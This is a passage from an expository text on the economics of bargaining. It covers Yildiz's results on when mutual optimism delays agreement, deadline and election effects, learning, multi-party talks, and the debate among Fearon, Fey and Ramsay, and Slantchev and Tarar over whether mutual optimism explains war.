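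Ali (2006), in *Waiting to settle*, works out where S ends up. If optimism is the same at every date, S approaches (1 + y)/(1 + δy) as we move back from the end, which is 1.25 in Ann and Bob's case. Each step back multiplies the distance from this value by δy and reverses its sign. With two players, y can't exceed 1, so the distance always shrinks. (With three or more it can exceed 1, and the argument may fail.)

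In a long game, the proposer keeps 1/(1 + δ), the same share as in Rubinstein's model, where the players take turns making offers. At δ = 0.6, the proposer keeps 0.625 and the other player gets 0.375. A player who receives an offer believes they will make the next one, so they hold out for as much as they would in Rubinstein's model, where they know they will.

### Why persistence matters

Ann and Bob fail to agree in the two-date game because their optimism ends abruptly. A date at which neither player expects to propose affects the talks in the same way as no date at all, so ending the game is equivalent to y falling from 1 to −1 between one date and the next. At the last date, the proposer's rent is the whole dollar, and each player is sure of getting it.

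Yildiz proves a second version of the theorem from this observation. The players also agree promptly if y never falls by more than (1 − δ)/δ from one date to the next, whatever its level. This covers players who stay very optimistic, were never very optimistic, or lose their optimism gradually. At δ = 0.9, the largest permitted fall is 0.11 per round, so y may fall from 1 to 0 over ten rounds without delaying a deal. A deadline can delay agreement because it removes all the players' optimism at once.

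So the same degree of optimism can produce a long delay or none. Anyone who attributes a strike to overconfidence on both sides would also have to show that both expected something to settle the question soon.

### What the argument assumes

Ann and Bob's beliefs are common knowledge. Bob yields at date 1 because he knows that Ann would otherwise hold out until date 3, and she knows that he knows. If neither knew how optimistic the other was, each would have a reason to exaggerate their own optimism, since in this model a player's payoff rises with it. Yildiz expected that such posturing would cause delays. Park (2022) later studied posturing in *Essays on the Theory of Bargaining and Economics of Matching Platforms*, using a related model in which the players also revise their beliefs. He found that a player always envies a more optimistic type, and will imitate that type if the other side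 thinks it likely enough that the optimism is real.

Yildiz credits Eddie Dekel with a simple example of delay caused by hidden beliefs. Suppose Ann is sure that she will make every offer. Bob may agree with her, in which case he will accept anything, even nothing. Or he may be convinced that he will make the offer at date 1 and Ann will make all the others. With δ at 0.6, this second kind of Bob expects to offer Ann 0.60 at date 1 and keep 0.40, which is worth 0.24 today. Ann can offer 0.24 and be sure of a deal, or demand the whole dollar and risk a refusal. If she thinks the probability that Bob agrees with her is above 0.76, she demands the whole dollar. If Bob is in fact the second kind, he refuses, and there is no deal at date 0. The supplier in Bebchuk's model takes the same gamble.

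The players also don't revise their beliefs during the talks. Ann treats each date's draw as independent of the others, so if chance picks Bob five times in a row, she is still as confident about the sixth draw as she was at the start. Without this assumption the theorem can fail. Yildiz describes players who each expect to be picked as long as the picks alternate, but who agree that anyone picked twice in a row will be favoured from then on. If δ is high, they refuse to settle until someone is picked twice in a row, and there is no limit on how long that might take. Independence fits cases where the upper hand shifts with passing events, but fits poorly where the parties learn something lasting about a mediator or a market from each round.

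Finally, this argument applies only to optimism about the players' shares in a future agreement. Ann's hopes are modest at date 0 because she can realise them only if Bob agrees, and Bob is stubborn. A player who expects to take an outside option, a fallback that needs nobody's consent, has no such reason to be modest.

Optimism that lasts for ever can still delay a deal if the dollar can grow, which it never does in Yildiz's model. Ortner (2012), in *Optimism, Delay and (In)Efficiency in a Stochastic Model of Bargaining*, lets the amount vary at random. Suppose that there are 0.84 dollars to divide, that the amount has an even chance each round of rising to 1 for good, and that δ is 0.9. A single owner would take the 0.84, since waiting is worth only about 0.82. Two players who are each always certain of making the next offer value waiting at about 0.86 between them, so they wait. Waiting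 is worth more to them because the proposer's rent will be larger when there is more to divide. But Ortner also shows that this waste vanishes as the time between offers shrinks towards zero, since the right to make any one offer is then worth almost nothing.

One might also object that Ann and Bob disagree about chance yet predict each other's moves perfectly. Whatever leads people to misjudge a mediator could lead them to misjudge each other. Yildiz raises this problem himself in *Bargaining with Optimism* and answers that the players don't need to start out with correct predictions. The result holds if each player rules out moves that can't be worth making, assumes that the other does so too, and repeats the reasoning as often as necessary. But a player who has just seen a baffling offer must still expect sensible play afterwards. Friedenberg, in *Bargaining Under Strategic Uncertainty*,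 allows players to be unsure of each other after a surprise move, and finds that delay can occur even without uncertainty about payoffs. The repeated reasoning is also a lot to ask of people. At δ = 0.9, the players in the example have to reason back through seven rounds before a deal becomes possible, and at 0.99 through 69.

### Disagreeing about whether the talks will break down

Ann and Bob might agree about who will make the offers but disagree about how long the talks can last. In a variant of the model, the dollar doesn't shrink, but the talks may collapse after any rejected offer, leaving both with nothing. Each player has their own estimate of that risk and knows the other's. Yildiz finds that they always reach a deal immediately, even in a two-date game and however far apart their estimates are.

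Suppose there are two dates and the players agree that each has an even chance of making the last offer. Ann thinks the risk of collapse is 5 per cent and Bob thinks it is 40 per cent. If the talks survive, the last proposer takes the dollar, so each expects 0.50. Ann therefore values waiting at 0.475 and Bob at 0.30. The total is 0.775, which is less than the dollar, so they settle. Ann's greater confidence doesn't prevent a deal, but it gets her better terms, since she gives up only 0.30 if she proposes and gets 0.475 if Bob does.

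At the last date, the proposer takes everything and the players agree on each one's chance of being the proposer, so their expectations add up to exactly 1. One date earlier, each player demands their own expectation multiplied by their own estimate of the chance that the talks survive. Both estimates are below 1, so the demands total less than 1 and there is a deal. One of the players gets the proposer's rent, and since they agree about the odds of proposing, their expectations again add up to exactly 1. The same argument applies at every earlier date, so there is always a deal and S never rises above 1.

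According to Yildiz, a disagreement about who makes the next offer can stop a deal, but a disagreement about breakdown is harmless, because the players find out who was right at different times. Chance picks the proposer at the start of date 1, while there is still a dollar to divide, and the pick decides who gets more of it. Ann can therefore hope to profit by waiting for it. The players learn whether the talks survive date 0 only when date 0 is over. If the talks do survive, Bob's earlier pessimism doesn't weaken his position, so Ann gains nothing by waiting to see him proved wrong. The same is true of players who disagree about future interest rates, provided they don't revise their views as they go.

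This variant is very different from the lawsuit, although both involve a disagreement about what happens if talks fail. Ann and Bob agree that a collapse leaves each of them with nothing, while the supplier and the customer both expect a trial but disagree about what it will pay.

### What Yildiz does not claim

Yildiz writes that he doesn't mean to deny that optimism causes delays. In his later survey, he says he is criticizing the "naive idea" that agreement is late simply because optimism is excessive. Agreements are often late in practice, so he looks for what must combine with optimism to cause delay.

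Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues offered optimism as an alternative to private information in explaining impasse, and argued that people see other people's biases but not their own. Yildiz replies that the natural way to model such people is to give them lasting optimism and no private information, and that in his model they would agree immediately. He concludes that Babcock and colleagues' argument rests on unstated assumptions.

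This criticism has less force for the cases those authors mostly studied, in which a judge imposes an outcome. In the survey, Yildiz accepts that the simple two-date model suits pretrial talks when the parties disagree about a final court decision, but says it may be misleading when they disagree about bargaining power more broadly. Many disputes fall between these two cases. He notes that different courts often rule on different parts of a case, and the parties can keep bargaining while the uncertainty gradually resolves.

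## When optimism does delay or prevent a deal

The immediate-agreement theorem applies to two players who can profit from their confidence only by making a deal with each other, expect no sudden shift in bargaining power, and learn nothing lasting while they negotiate. If any of these conditions fails, or if a third player joins, optimism can again waste a large part of the dollar.

### Optimism about an outside option

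Ann does not need Bob's consent to take an outside option, such as a job at another firm or a sale to another buyer, so his stubbornness does not make her less optimistic about it.

That alone does not stop a deal. In Yildiz's *Bargaining without a Common Prior*, only Ann has an outside option. Suppose she is sure she can walk away with 0.50 at any date, while Bob is sure she would get nothing. They learn what the option is worth at the start of each date. They agree that each is equally likely to make any offer, and δ is 0.9.

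With two dates, they fail to settle at date 0. Ann expects 0.75 from the last date, because she would take the whole dollar if she proposes and thinks Bob would have to match her option if he does. Bob expects 0.50, because he thinks there will be nothing to match. After discounting, they demand 0.675 and 0.45 at date 0, which adds up to 1.125, more than the dollar available. With three dates the total is 1.01, still more than a dollar, so they wait again. With four or more, they settle at once.

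Ann's option is worth only half the dollar, and Bob expects no option of his own. In the short game, their demands add up to more than a dollar only because the last proposer can take so much, and that advantage matters less when the last date is far away. Yildiz proves more generally that for any option worth less than the dollar, talks that can last long enough end at date 0, although in some cases they end with Ann walking out.

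Now suppose each player is sure that they will have an option worth B from date 1 onwards and that the other will have none. Each refuses anything below δB at date 0, so they can't agree if 2δB is more than 1. At δ = 0.9, this happens when B is above 1/(2δ) ≈ 0.556. Adding dates makes no difference, because neither player's demand depends on what the other will concede later. As in the lawsuit, the two expected fallbacks add up to more than a deal is worth.

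When B is 0.60, each player demands 0.54. If the players discover what an option is worth only at the end of each date, someone opts out at date 1 and the talks end. If Ann was right about her option, she gets 0.60, worth 0.54 at date 0, and Bob gets nothing, so together they lose 46 per cent of the dollar. If both were wrong about their options, they lose all of it.

### Deadlines

Negotiators often settle just before a deadline, and lawyers speak of settlements on the courthouse steps. Alvin Roth and colleagues reported the same pattern in laboratory bargaining in 1988. *Durability, Deadline, and Election Effects in Bargaining* (Simsek and Yildiz, 2016) attributes this deadline effect to optimism.

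Suppose that k rounds remain before the last date, and let y be the players' optimism about who will propose then. Ann and Bob can each get their chance of taking the whole dollar on that date simply by waiting, so today they demand at least δᵏ(1 + y) between them. No deal is possible if this is more than 1, or equivalently if

y > (1 − δᵏ)/δᵏ

The right side is the value that waiting destroys, as a fraction of what remains. If the condition holds at date 0, it holds at every later date before the last, because k only gets smaller. The players then wait until the last date and settle. For δ = 0.9, the numbers are:

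| Rounds until the last date | Optimism needed for delay | Share of the dollar lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.23 | 19% |
| 3 | 0.37 | 27% |
| 4 | 0.52 | 34% |
| 5 | 0.69 | 41% |
| 6 | 0.88 | 47% |

Because the players wait only if δᵏ is more than 1/(1 + y), they lose less than y/(1 + y) of the dollar. With two players, this limit is 29 per cent if each puts their own chance at 0.7, and half if each is certain. The limit can be higher with more players, because y can be as large as the number of players minus one. Ali points out that three players stuck before a deadline can lose up to two thirds.

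Both players can work out at date 0 when they will settle and how much they will have lost by then, but each expects to be the one who takes what remains. When six rounds remain and each is certain of proposing, both value waiting at 0.53. Both would prefer a contract that gives the whole dollar to whichever player chance picks at date 1, which each values at 0.90, so the delay is inefficient by their own estimates. Yildiz uses such a contract to make this point in his review. The players don't sign it because the model only lets them offer fixed divisions of the dollar. In the one-shot lawsuit, by contrast, a trial was the best plan available by the parties' own estimates.

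A deadline has this effect because the proposer's advantage at the last date is permanent. Other events can also create a permanent advantage. Suppose two parties in a legislature are bargaining over a bill, and the winner of the next election will make every offer from then on. The loser would gain nothing by waiting, so the winner takes the whole dollar, even if the talks could continue indefinitely. If each party thinks it has a 0.7 chance of winning and δ is 0.9, they will not pass the bill when the election is three rounds away or less, and waiting loses them up to 27 per cent of the dollar's value. If the election is four rounds away, they settle now.

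Simsek and Yildiz call this the election effect. In their account, political capital is highest just after an election and falls as the next one approaches. Optimistic players delay whenever they expect bargaining power to become more durable soon. Delay is more likely when the players are more optimistic and less likely when they are unsure about the timing of the deadline.

A rush to settle at the deadline is weak evidence of optimism on its own, because a party hiding its reservation value may also hold out until then.

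### Waiting for the other side to learn

In the theorem, Ann's forecast stays the same however often chance picks Bob. In *Waiting to Persuade*, both players learn from what they see. Yildiz describes the reasoning roughly as follows. Ann believes she has the stronger position, so she expects events to show it and Bob then to accept her terms. If Bob is likely to learn quickly, waiting is worthwhile. Bob reasons the same way about Ann.

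In the model, each player starts out as if they had already watched n draws of the proposer. Let n be 10. Ann's beliefs are those of someone who saw chance pick her 8 times, and Bob's are those of someone who saw chance pick her once. Ann therefore puts her chance of making any future offer at 0.8, Bob puts it at 0.1, and their optimism is 0.7. Both then add each new draw to their own count. After t draws, of which m went to Ann, their estimates are

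(8 + m)/(10 + t) and (1 + m)/(10 + t)

The gap between the players' estimates is 7/(10 + t), whatever the draws were. Both players therefore know from the start how fast their disagreement will shrink, but not whose estimate will turn out closer to the truth.

The share each player expects from a deal is proportional to that player's current estimate of their own chance of being randomly picked in a round, so each gains by changing the other's mind. Ann expects to be picked in about 56 of the first 70 rounds, after which Bob would put her chance at 0.71. Bob expects her to be picked in about 7 of them, after which Ann would put her chance at 0.19. If each is in fact picked 35 times, Ann will put her chance at 0.54 and Bob will put it at 0.45.

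Early on, a single draw changes these estimates a lot. If Ann is picked in the first round, Bob's estimate of her chance of being picked rises from 0.1 to 0.18. By round 70, one more draw changes it by about 0.01 or less. Each player stops waiting when what the other would learn in the next round is no longer worth the cost of the delay.

Yildiz shows that the players settle on a fixed date, which both know from the beginning, whatever happens before then. The fall in optimism over one round is y(t) − y(t+1), and the cost of a round is (1 − δ)/δ. The settlement date lies between the time when the fall is twice the cost and the time when the two are equal. These bounds come from his later review, which corrects an algebraic mistake in the original proof. If δ is 0.999, the cost is about 0.001, and the players in the example settle between about date 48 and date 73. They lose between 5 and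 7 per cent of the dollar by waiting.

The players still disagree about the odds by between 0.08 and 0.12 when they settle. Their optimism would take nearly 7,000 rounds to fall to 0.001, the level Yildiz calls negligible because it can never cause a delay. They settle long before then because neither would teach the other enough by waiting longer.

Firm beliefs can therefore remove the delay. If Ann and Bob again start at 0.8 and 0.1, but as if each had seen 700 draws instead of 10, they settle at once. They are as optimistic as before and will stay so for much longer, but no plausible run of draws would change the other's mind soon enough to make waiting worthwhile. Beliefs of intermediate firmness can make the delay longer than it was with 10 draws. If they start as if each had seen 100 draws, they settle between about date 86 and date 164, and lose between 8 and 15 per cent.

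According to Yildiz, players can lose at most about 17 per cent in this way. The corrected bounds only place the worst case between about 12 and 22 per cent, so the 17 per cent figure is approximate.

Making offers more often does not remove the loss if the players learn from events that take time. Suppose that optimism starts at 0.7 and halves in a year, that the players discount the future by 5 per cent a year, and that they can make offers as often as they like. The bounds then imply that they settle between about 20 and 33 months from the start and lose 8 to 13 per cent of the deal's value through the delay. If optimism took 14 years or more to halve, they would settle immediately. They would also settle almost immediately if it vanished within days, since they would not have to wait long for it to disappear.

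The single settlement date depends on both players' beliefs being equally firm. If Ann's beliefs are firmer than Bob's, the date can vary with the draws. The result also depends on Ann expecting Bob to draw the same lessons from events as she does. Daron Acemoglu, Victor Chernozhukov and Yildiz showed in 2007 that a small change in what people assume about the evidence can make beliefs that would have converged drift apart permanently. A player who expected that would have less reason to wait.

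### News about a case or a market

The parties to a lawsuit can learn about their chances before the trial from documents, witnesses or rulings on motions. In Yasutora Watanabe's 2006 model of malpractice suits, which he fitted to cases from Florida, parties who learn nothing either settle on the first day or go to court, so only parties who expect to learn settle after a delay.

Vasserman and Yildiz (2018), in *Pretrial Negotiations Under Optimism*, study parties who are optimistic about the judge's decision and know that public information about the case may arrive before the trial. If it arrives, they settle immediately. If it doesn't, they may settle at once, at a particular date before the deadline, at the deadline, or not at all, depending on how optimistic they are. Vasserman and Yildiz report that this pattern of settlements and trials fits what is known about real cases.

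In a model by John Thanassoulis, which Yildiz presents in simplified form, a seller and a buyer disagree about how likely it is that a second buyer exists. If one turns up, competition raises the price to the full value of the good. Each day without a second buyer lowers both estimates, so the parties may wait until they are close enough to settle. The seller's confidence matters as well as the gap between the estimates. A seller who is nearly certain that a second buyer exists barely revises that belief as the days pass, and a buyer who knows this may give in immediately, so a more optimistic seller can mean a faster deal.

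### Three or more parties

Optimism can also delay a deal without any deadline or learning if more than two parties must agree. Ali extends the shrinking-dollar model to larger groups in which everyone must accept an offer. Optimism is still the sum of the players' estimates of their own chances, minus 1.

Suppose that the players will share the same beliefs from date 2 onwards, and are optimistic only about who will propose at date 1. Together they expect exactly one dollar from date 2, so the proposer at date 1 gains a rent of 1 − δ. The sum of what they expect at date 1 is therefore 1 + y(1 − δ). Waiting from date 0 to date 1 costs the group 1 − δ, but each player also counts on winning the rent, and together they overcount it by y(1 − δ), which is worth δy(1 − δ) at date 0. They refuse to settle at date 0 if this is more than the cost, which is to say if

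δy > 1

Two players can never meet this condition, but three can if they are optimistic enough. The three players' estimates of their own chances must add up to more than 1 + 1/δ, which is always more than 2, so the estimates must average more than two thirds. Ali calls this extreme optimism.

When the optimism lasts, the same condition makes the recurrence for S(t) unstable. As one works back from the end, the sum of the players' expectations swings further from its balance point at each step until a deal becomes impossible. Ali's example has five dates, a δ of 0.57, and three players who are each certain of making every offer.

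| Date | Total demanded, δS(t+1) | Result | S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | deal | 3 |
| 3 | 1.71 | no deal | 1.71 |
| 2 | 0.97 | deal | 1.05 |
| 1 | 0.60 | deal | 1.80 |
| 0 | 1.03 | no deal | 1.03 |

At date 2, the proposer has to give the others almost as much as they would get by waiting, and keeps only 0.35. Since nobody expects much from date 2, the proposer at date 1 can get the others to agree by giving them 0.20 each, and keeps 0.60. All three are certain they will be the proposer at date 1, so at date 0 each demands 0.34, which is what 0.60 a round later is worth to them. The three demands add up to slightly more than the dollar, so the parties wait one round and lose 43 per cent of its value.

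In a longer game with 51 dates, the same three players can agree at dates 1, 3, 5 and so on, but not at dates 0, 2 and 4. Ali compares this to the stalemates and ripe moments that people describe in real negotiations. He concedes that people are unlikely to reason back through so many rounds, and offers the cycle as a metaphor.

The loss depends on how heavily the players discount each round. In Ali's simulations, three players who each put their own chance of proposing at 0.9 wait one round and lose 10 per cent when δ is 0.9. Ten players who are each certain of proposing also wait one round, but lose 88 per cent when δ is 0.12. The rent they are waiting for is never more than 1 − δ, so the loss cannot exceed y(1 − δ)/(1 + y(1 − δ)). For three players who are each certain of proposing, this limit is 17 per cent at δ = 0.9 and 2 per cent at 0.99. The loss disappears as offers come faster,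 as it does in Ortner's model, but the loss before a deadline does not.

Ali also finds that majority rule may waste less than unanimity when players are optimistic, because a proposer who needs only some of the others' votes can leave the rest out of the deal.

In bargaining with several possible partners, it also matters what the parties are optimistic about. Yildiz takes an example from Alberto Galasso's work, in which a firm is choosing between two neighbouring cities for a factory and asks each for a concession. A city gains 1 from having the factory and θ from having it next door. Suppose θ and δ are both 0.9, and the city in talks expects to make the offer half the time if the firm comes back. If it thinks the chance of the firm coming back is 0.5, it would rather wait, because it will probably benefit from its neighbour's factory without making a concession. If it thinks the chance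 is 0.9, it settles now. But being more optimistic about making the offer never makes a city settle sooner.

### How these delays differ from delays caused by private information

In the deadline and learning models, everyone knows from the start that there will be a delay and how long it will last. With private information, delay is usually only a possibility. In Bebchuk's lawsuit, the supplier learns something from a refusal only because half of the customers accept. If every customer were sure to refuse, a refusal would reveal nothing. In *Waiting to Persuade*, the information comes from events outside the talks, so the players can learn during a delay they both foresaw.

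In principle, researchers could tell the explanations apart by asking the parties at the start when they expect to settle. Optimistic parties who are waiting for a hearing or an election should name similar dates, while parties who are testing each other should be unsure. Actual settlement dates are less informative on their own, because disputes differ in their stakes and deadlines and will settle at different times under either explanation.

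Delay that persists when offers are frequent does not clearly distinguish optimism from private information either. When one side makes demands to find out what the other is willing to pay, the delay becomes negligible as offers come faster, as Ronald Coase conjectured. But *Uncertainty about Uncertainty and Delay in Bargaining* (Feinberg and Skrzypacz, 2005) shows that delay can survive frequent offers if the buyer knows what the good is worth to them but not what the seller believes about that value.

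Friedenberg derives delays from uncertainty about surprise moves, without private information about payoffs or different priors about outside events. She attributes the delays to second-order optimism, which concerns what one bargainer believes about the other's hopes. For instance, Ann might hold back a generous early offer because she thinks it would lead Bob to expect an even better one. This could matter most between parties who have dealt with each other for years. Friedenberg (2019), in *Supplement to "Bargaining Under Strategic Uncertainty"*, argues that in some long relationships the parties can learn each other's preferences, so hidden information about those preferences doesn't easily explain why talks fail.

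Most real disputes probably involve both different priors and private information. Yildiz leaves out private information to isolate the effect of different priors. He also warns that any such model is sensitive to what the players know about each other's beliefs. Jonathan Weinstein and Yildiz showed in 2009 that for any date and any division of the dollar, there is a situation almost indistinguishable from Rubinstein's in which players who reason correctly wait until that date and then agree on that division.

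## Whether rational parties can both be optimistic: the dispute over war

Most models of optimism assume that the parties disagree about their prospects and predict what they will do. Political scientists have argued more about whether rational parties can disagree in this way at all, because one of the best-known explanations of war requires that they can.

The historian Geoffrey Blainey claimed in *The Causes of War* that a crisis usually ends in war because the two states have "conflicting estimates of their bargaining power". The arithmetic is the same as in the lawsuit. Suppose East and West dispute a territory worth 1 to each, and a war would cost each 0.1, whoever won. If East thinks it has a 0.7 chance of winning, it will accept no less than 0.6 of the territory. If West thinks East's chance is 0.4, it will give up no more than 0.5.

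James Fearon asked in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why rational leaders would hold such estimates. If both put East's chance at 0.55, any division that gave East between 0.45 and 0.65 would leave both better off than a war. Leaders who know this have a strong reason to find out why their estimates differ. Fearon thought the difference would have to come from private information, such as what each side knows about its own troops. He argued that the two sides may fail to share it because each can gain by hiding or exaggerating its strength.

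### Aumann's theorem

Fearon's reasoning relies on a common prior. Robert Aumann's theorem of 1976 shows how much follows from that assumption.

Suppose there are four equally likely situations, and East would win a war in situations 1 and 4. East's spies can tell whether the situation is one of the first two or one of the last two. West's spies can recognise situation 4 but cannot tell the other three apart.

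| Situation | Winner | East thinks it could be | West thinks it could be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | East | 1 or 2 | 1, 2 or 3 |
| 2 | West | 1 or 2 | 1, 2 or 3 |
| 3 | West | 3 or 4 | 1, 2 or 3 |
| 4 | East | 3 or 4 | 4 |

If the true situation is 1, East puts its own chance of winning at 1/2 and West puts East's chance at 1/3, so they are mutually optimistic. Each can work out the other's estimate, but the estimates are not common knowledge. This is because West cannot rule out situation 3, and in situation 3 East could not rule out situation 4, where West would be certain that East would win.

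Suppose they now announce their estimates in turn. When West announces 1/3, East learns that the situation is not 4. East still thinks it could be 1 or 2, so it announces 1/2. If the situation had been 3, East would have known it and announced zero. West can therefore rule out situation 3, and it raises its estimate of East's chance to 1/2. They now agree, having told each other only their estimates.

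Aumann's proof is an averaging argument. If the estimates are common knowledge, both sides know they are in some set of situations where East's estimate is always p and West's is always q. East's information divides this set into parts. East's estimate is p in every part, so its average over the whole set is also p. The same reasoning gives q for West. Both averages equal the probability of the same event, given the same set and the same prior, so p and q must be equal.

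The argument also applies to bets, in which one side gains what the other loses. With a common prior, it cannot be common knowledge that both sides expect to gain, because their average gains over the set would both have to be positive and also add up to zero. Economists call results of this kind no-bet or no-trade theorems. Hellman explains in *Almost Common Priors* that the converse is also true. If the parties' beliefs could not have come from any common prior, there is some bet that both would want to make, and this would be common knowledge.

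### Why an opponent's willingness to fight is news

A war is a worse proposition than a bet, because the two sides together lose by it. Fey and Ramsay, in *Mutual Optimism and War* (2007), therefore asked whether mutual optimism could cause a war between states with a common prior. They set three conditions:

- Both states know that war is wasteful.
- War happens only if both prefer it to a negotiated settlement, because either can choose the settlement instead.
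- When war is about to begin, this is self-evident to both, and therefore common knowledge.

These conditions exclude other causes of war. A state that did not expect to gain by fighting would accept the settlement, so any war would have to come from optimism on both sides.

They explain the reasoning with a dice game. Ann and Bob each roll a die and look only at their own. If both agree, they bet 1 on who has the higher number, and each pays a fee of less than 1/6 to play. Suppose Ann rolls a 4. Three numbers are lower and two are higher, so the bet looks worth 1/6 to her before the fee.

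But Bob would refuse with a 3 or less, so if he agrees, he has at least a 4, and Ann can at best tie with her 4. A 5 isn't worth playing either, because if Bob has a 4, 5 or 6, she is equally likely to win, tie or lose, and she still pays the fee. Only a player with a 6 would agree to play, and since two 6s tie, nobody ever plays.

The die roll is like a state's secret report on its army or its allies. A rational leader who sees that an opponent is willing to fight should become less confident, because the opponent has probably received a good report too.

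The proof for war uses the same averaging as Aumann's. Let W be the set of situations in which war breaks out. For each side, let p be its chance of winning, r its share under the settlement and c its cost of war. In every situation in W, each side must expect at least as much from war as from the settlement, so this also holds on average:

E[p₁ | W] ≥ E[r₁ | W] + E[c₁ | W]

E[p₂ | W] ≥ E[r₂ | W] + E[c₂ | W]

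The two chances of winning add up to 1, and so do the two shares. Adding the inequalities together gives 1 ≥ 1 plus the costs of war, which is impossible, so war does not break out in any situation. This result does not depend on how the parties negotiate, because the settlement can vary with the situation in any way, including with what each side privately knows.

The theorem also holds for some irrational leaders, such as one who notices good news when it arrives but draws no conclusion from hearing nothing. This leader is too confident on quiet days, but the estimate on those days is still accurate as an average over all days, so the averaging argument still works.

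It fails for other mistakes. In a simplified version of one of Fey and Ramsay's examples, there are three situations with probabilities in the ratio 2:3:2, and East wins only in the middle one. East recognises the middle situation when it occurs. In each of the others, it thinks it might be in the middle one, not realising that if it were, it would be certain of winning. East therefore puts its chance of winning at 3/5 in both situations where it is sure to lose. West cannot tell the three apart and puts its own chance at 4/7. If war costs each side 0.05 and the settlement is an even split, both prefer to fight in all three situations.

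Fey and Ramsay illustrate their result with a hot line. If both sides know that they are about to fight and either can still telephone the other, at least one will want to make a proposal that the other will accept. They conclude that scholars should look beyond mutual optimism for the causes of war, for instance to states' inability to commit to agreements as the balance of power shifts.

### The reply: a state cannot decline a war

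In *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (2011), Slantchev and Tarar object that Fey and Ramsay's conditions allow one state to impose peace on another that would rather fight. Unlike someone who declines a bet, a state that declines to fight may still be attacked unless it offers its opponent a concession.

Fey and Ramsay give an example with no uncertainty. West and East both know that each has an even chance of winning and that war would cost each of them 0.25, so war is worth 0.25 to each. The settlement gives West 0.8 and East 0.2. East would do better by fighting, but under their conditions West can choose the settlement and East has to accept it. Since neither side is uncertain, beliefs do not explain the peace.

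Slantchev and Tarar prefer the standard model of crisis bargaining, in which West makes one offer and East either accepts it or fights. West does not know whether East is strong, with a 0.75 chance of winning, or weak, with a 0.25 chance. If war costs each side 0.1, a strong East will accept any offer of at least 0.65, and a weak East will accept any offer of at least 0.15.

By offering 0.65, West can make sure of peace and keep 0.35. If it offers 0.15, it keeps 0.85 if East is weak, and fights a war worth 0.15 if East is strong. When West thinks the two are equally likely, the low offer is worth 0.50 on average, so West makes it and knowingly accepts an even chance of war. The supplier in Bebchuk's lawsuit takes the same gamble. In general, West makes the low offer when it puts the probability that East is strong below

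k = (p_strong − p_weak) / (p_strong − p_weak + total costs)

which is 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71, in this example. Slantchev and Tarar call West optimistic if it is below this threshold, and they call East optimistic if it is strong. War then occurs in this model if and only if both sides are optimistic. They still regard the war as a joint decision, since West could have bought peace with a higher offer and East could have accepted the low one.

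Fey and Ramsay had already objected to explanations of this kind. Once East refuses 0.15, West knows that East is strong, so West is no longer optimistic when the war begins. West would now rather offer 0.65 than fight, but the model doesn't allow a second offer.

Slantchev and Tarar answer that this depends on there being only two types of opponent. Suppose East could also be moderately strong, with a 0.5 chance of winning, and West thinks the three types are equally likely. West still does best by offering 0.15. If East refuses, West knows that East is either moderate or strong. A second offer of 0.40, which only the moderate type would accept, is worth 0.375 to West, whereas an offer of 0.65 would leave it with 0.35. So West would gamble again if it could. Slantchev and Tarar admit that enough refusals would end West's optimism, but they argue that the question is how states lose their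 optimism, and that talks that risk war are one way.

They also argue that a permanent hot line would have absurd consequences. If West could reopen the talks every time East decided to fight, West would never need to concede anything, and East would be stuck with the existing division forever, even when war would be better for it. East can put pressure on West only if there is some point after which West can no longer reopen the talks.

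The dice game also makes it too easy for the players to learn from each other's choices. A player who agrees to bet reveals a good roll, because someone with a bad roll would gain nothing by agreeing. In a crisis, however, a weak state has a reason to seem eager to fight, since its opponent may give way. A threat is therefore weaker evidence of strength than an accepted bet, unless making the threat carries a real risk of war.

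Both theorems are correct for their own models. The dispute is over whether a state can still get an acceptable settlement at the last minute. A last-minute settlement is realistic for two firms in a lawsuit, which can settle at any time until the verdict, but much less so for a state whose opponent may attack without warning.

### Wars without optimism, and optimism without war

Fey and Ramsay later dropped the condition that both sides must choose war. In *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight* (2011) and *Reasoning about War with Uncertainty about Victory* (2019), they found that when either side can start a war alone, mutual optimism need be neither necessary nor sufficient for war.

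In one example, East and West each have a new weapon, a defence against it, or neither. The three cases are equally likely, and each state knows only its own. The table gives East's chance of winning, and West's chances follow the same pattern.

| East has | West has the weapon | West has the defence | West has neither | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the weapon | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.57 |
| the defence | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.57 |
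| neither | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.37 |

Peace gives each side 0.5, and each side loses 0.05 by fighting. A state with the weapon or the defence expects about 0.52 from a war, so it is optimistic. In the only equilibrium, states with the weapon attack and the others don't.

East's decision matters only if West is not going to attack, which means that West does not have the weapon. Against such an opponent, East has a 0.6 chance of winning with the weapon, which makes attacking worthwhile, but only a 0.5 chance with the defence. A state with the defence is optimistic because it does well against the weapon, but an opponent with the weapon will attack whatever that state decides. Two states with the defence therefore do not go to war, although both are optimistic. War does occur when a state with the weapon meets a state with neither, although only one of them is optimistic.

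War can occur even if nobody is optimistic. Suppose that one state in three has a hidden weakness, and that a sound state beats a weak one 65 per cent of the time. States of the same kind are evenly matched, and war costs each side 0.1. On average, a war is worth 0.45 to a sound state and 0.30 to a weak one, so all of them prefer peace at 0.5, and there is a peaceful equilibrium. But in another equilibrium every sound state attacks, because an opponent who holds back must be weak, and attacking a weak opponent is worth 0.55, more than the 0.5 from peace. War then breaks out in eight cases out of nine, and both kinds of state do worse on average than in the peaceful equilibrium. This war happens mainly because states expect an attack, rather than because they are confident of winning.

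Fey and Ramsay prove more generally that mutual optimism is never necessary for war when either side can start one. Any equilibrium with war includes some situation in which the states fight without both being optimistic. Every equilibrium in which states do not randomise carries some risk of war if at least one side could be optimistic, and a peaceful equilibrium exists if neither could be. They compare this to an office that two students share. The light is often on when both are there, but it is also on when only one is there, so the presence of both does not explain the light.

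This is a demanding test of Blainey's claim, because he wrote that wars *usually* begin with conflicting estimates, which could be true even if some wars begin without them. Historical and statistical evidence is needed to establish how often leaders on both sides are optimistic.

### What counts as mutual optimism

Whether mutual optimism causes war in these models depends heavily on what the term means. Fey and Ramsay (2016), in *Mutual Optimism in the Bargaining Model of War*, call Slantchev and Tarar's definition essentially tautological, because it counts West as optimistic exactly when West would make an offer that risks war. The definition also has the odd consequence that war can become less likely as West grows more confident. In the example with two types, West is optimistic, and so makes the low offer, whenever it puts the probability that East is strong below 0.71. War follows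 70 per cent of the time if that probability is 0.7, but only 10 per cent of the time if it is 0.1.

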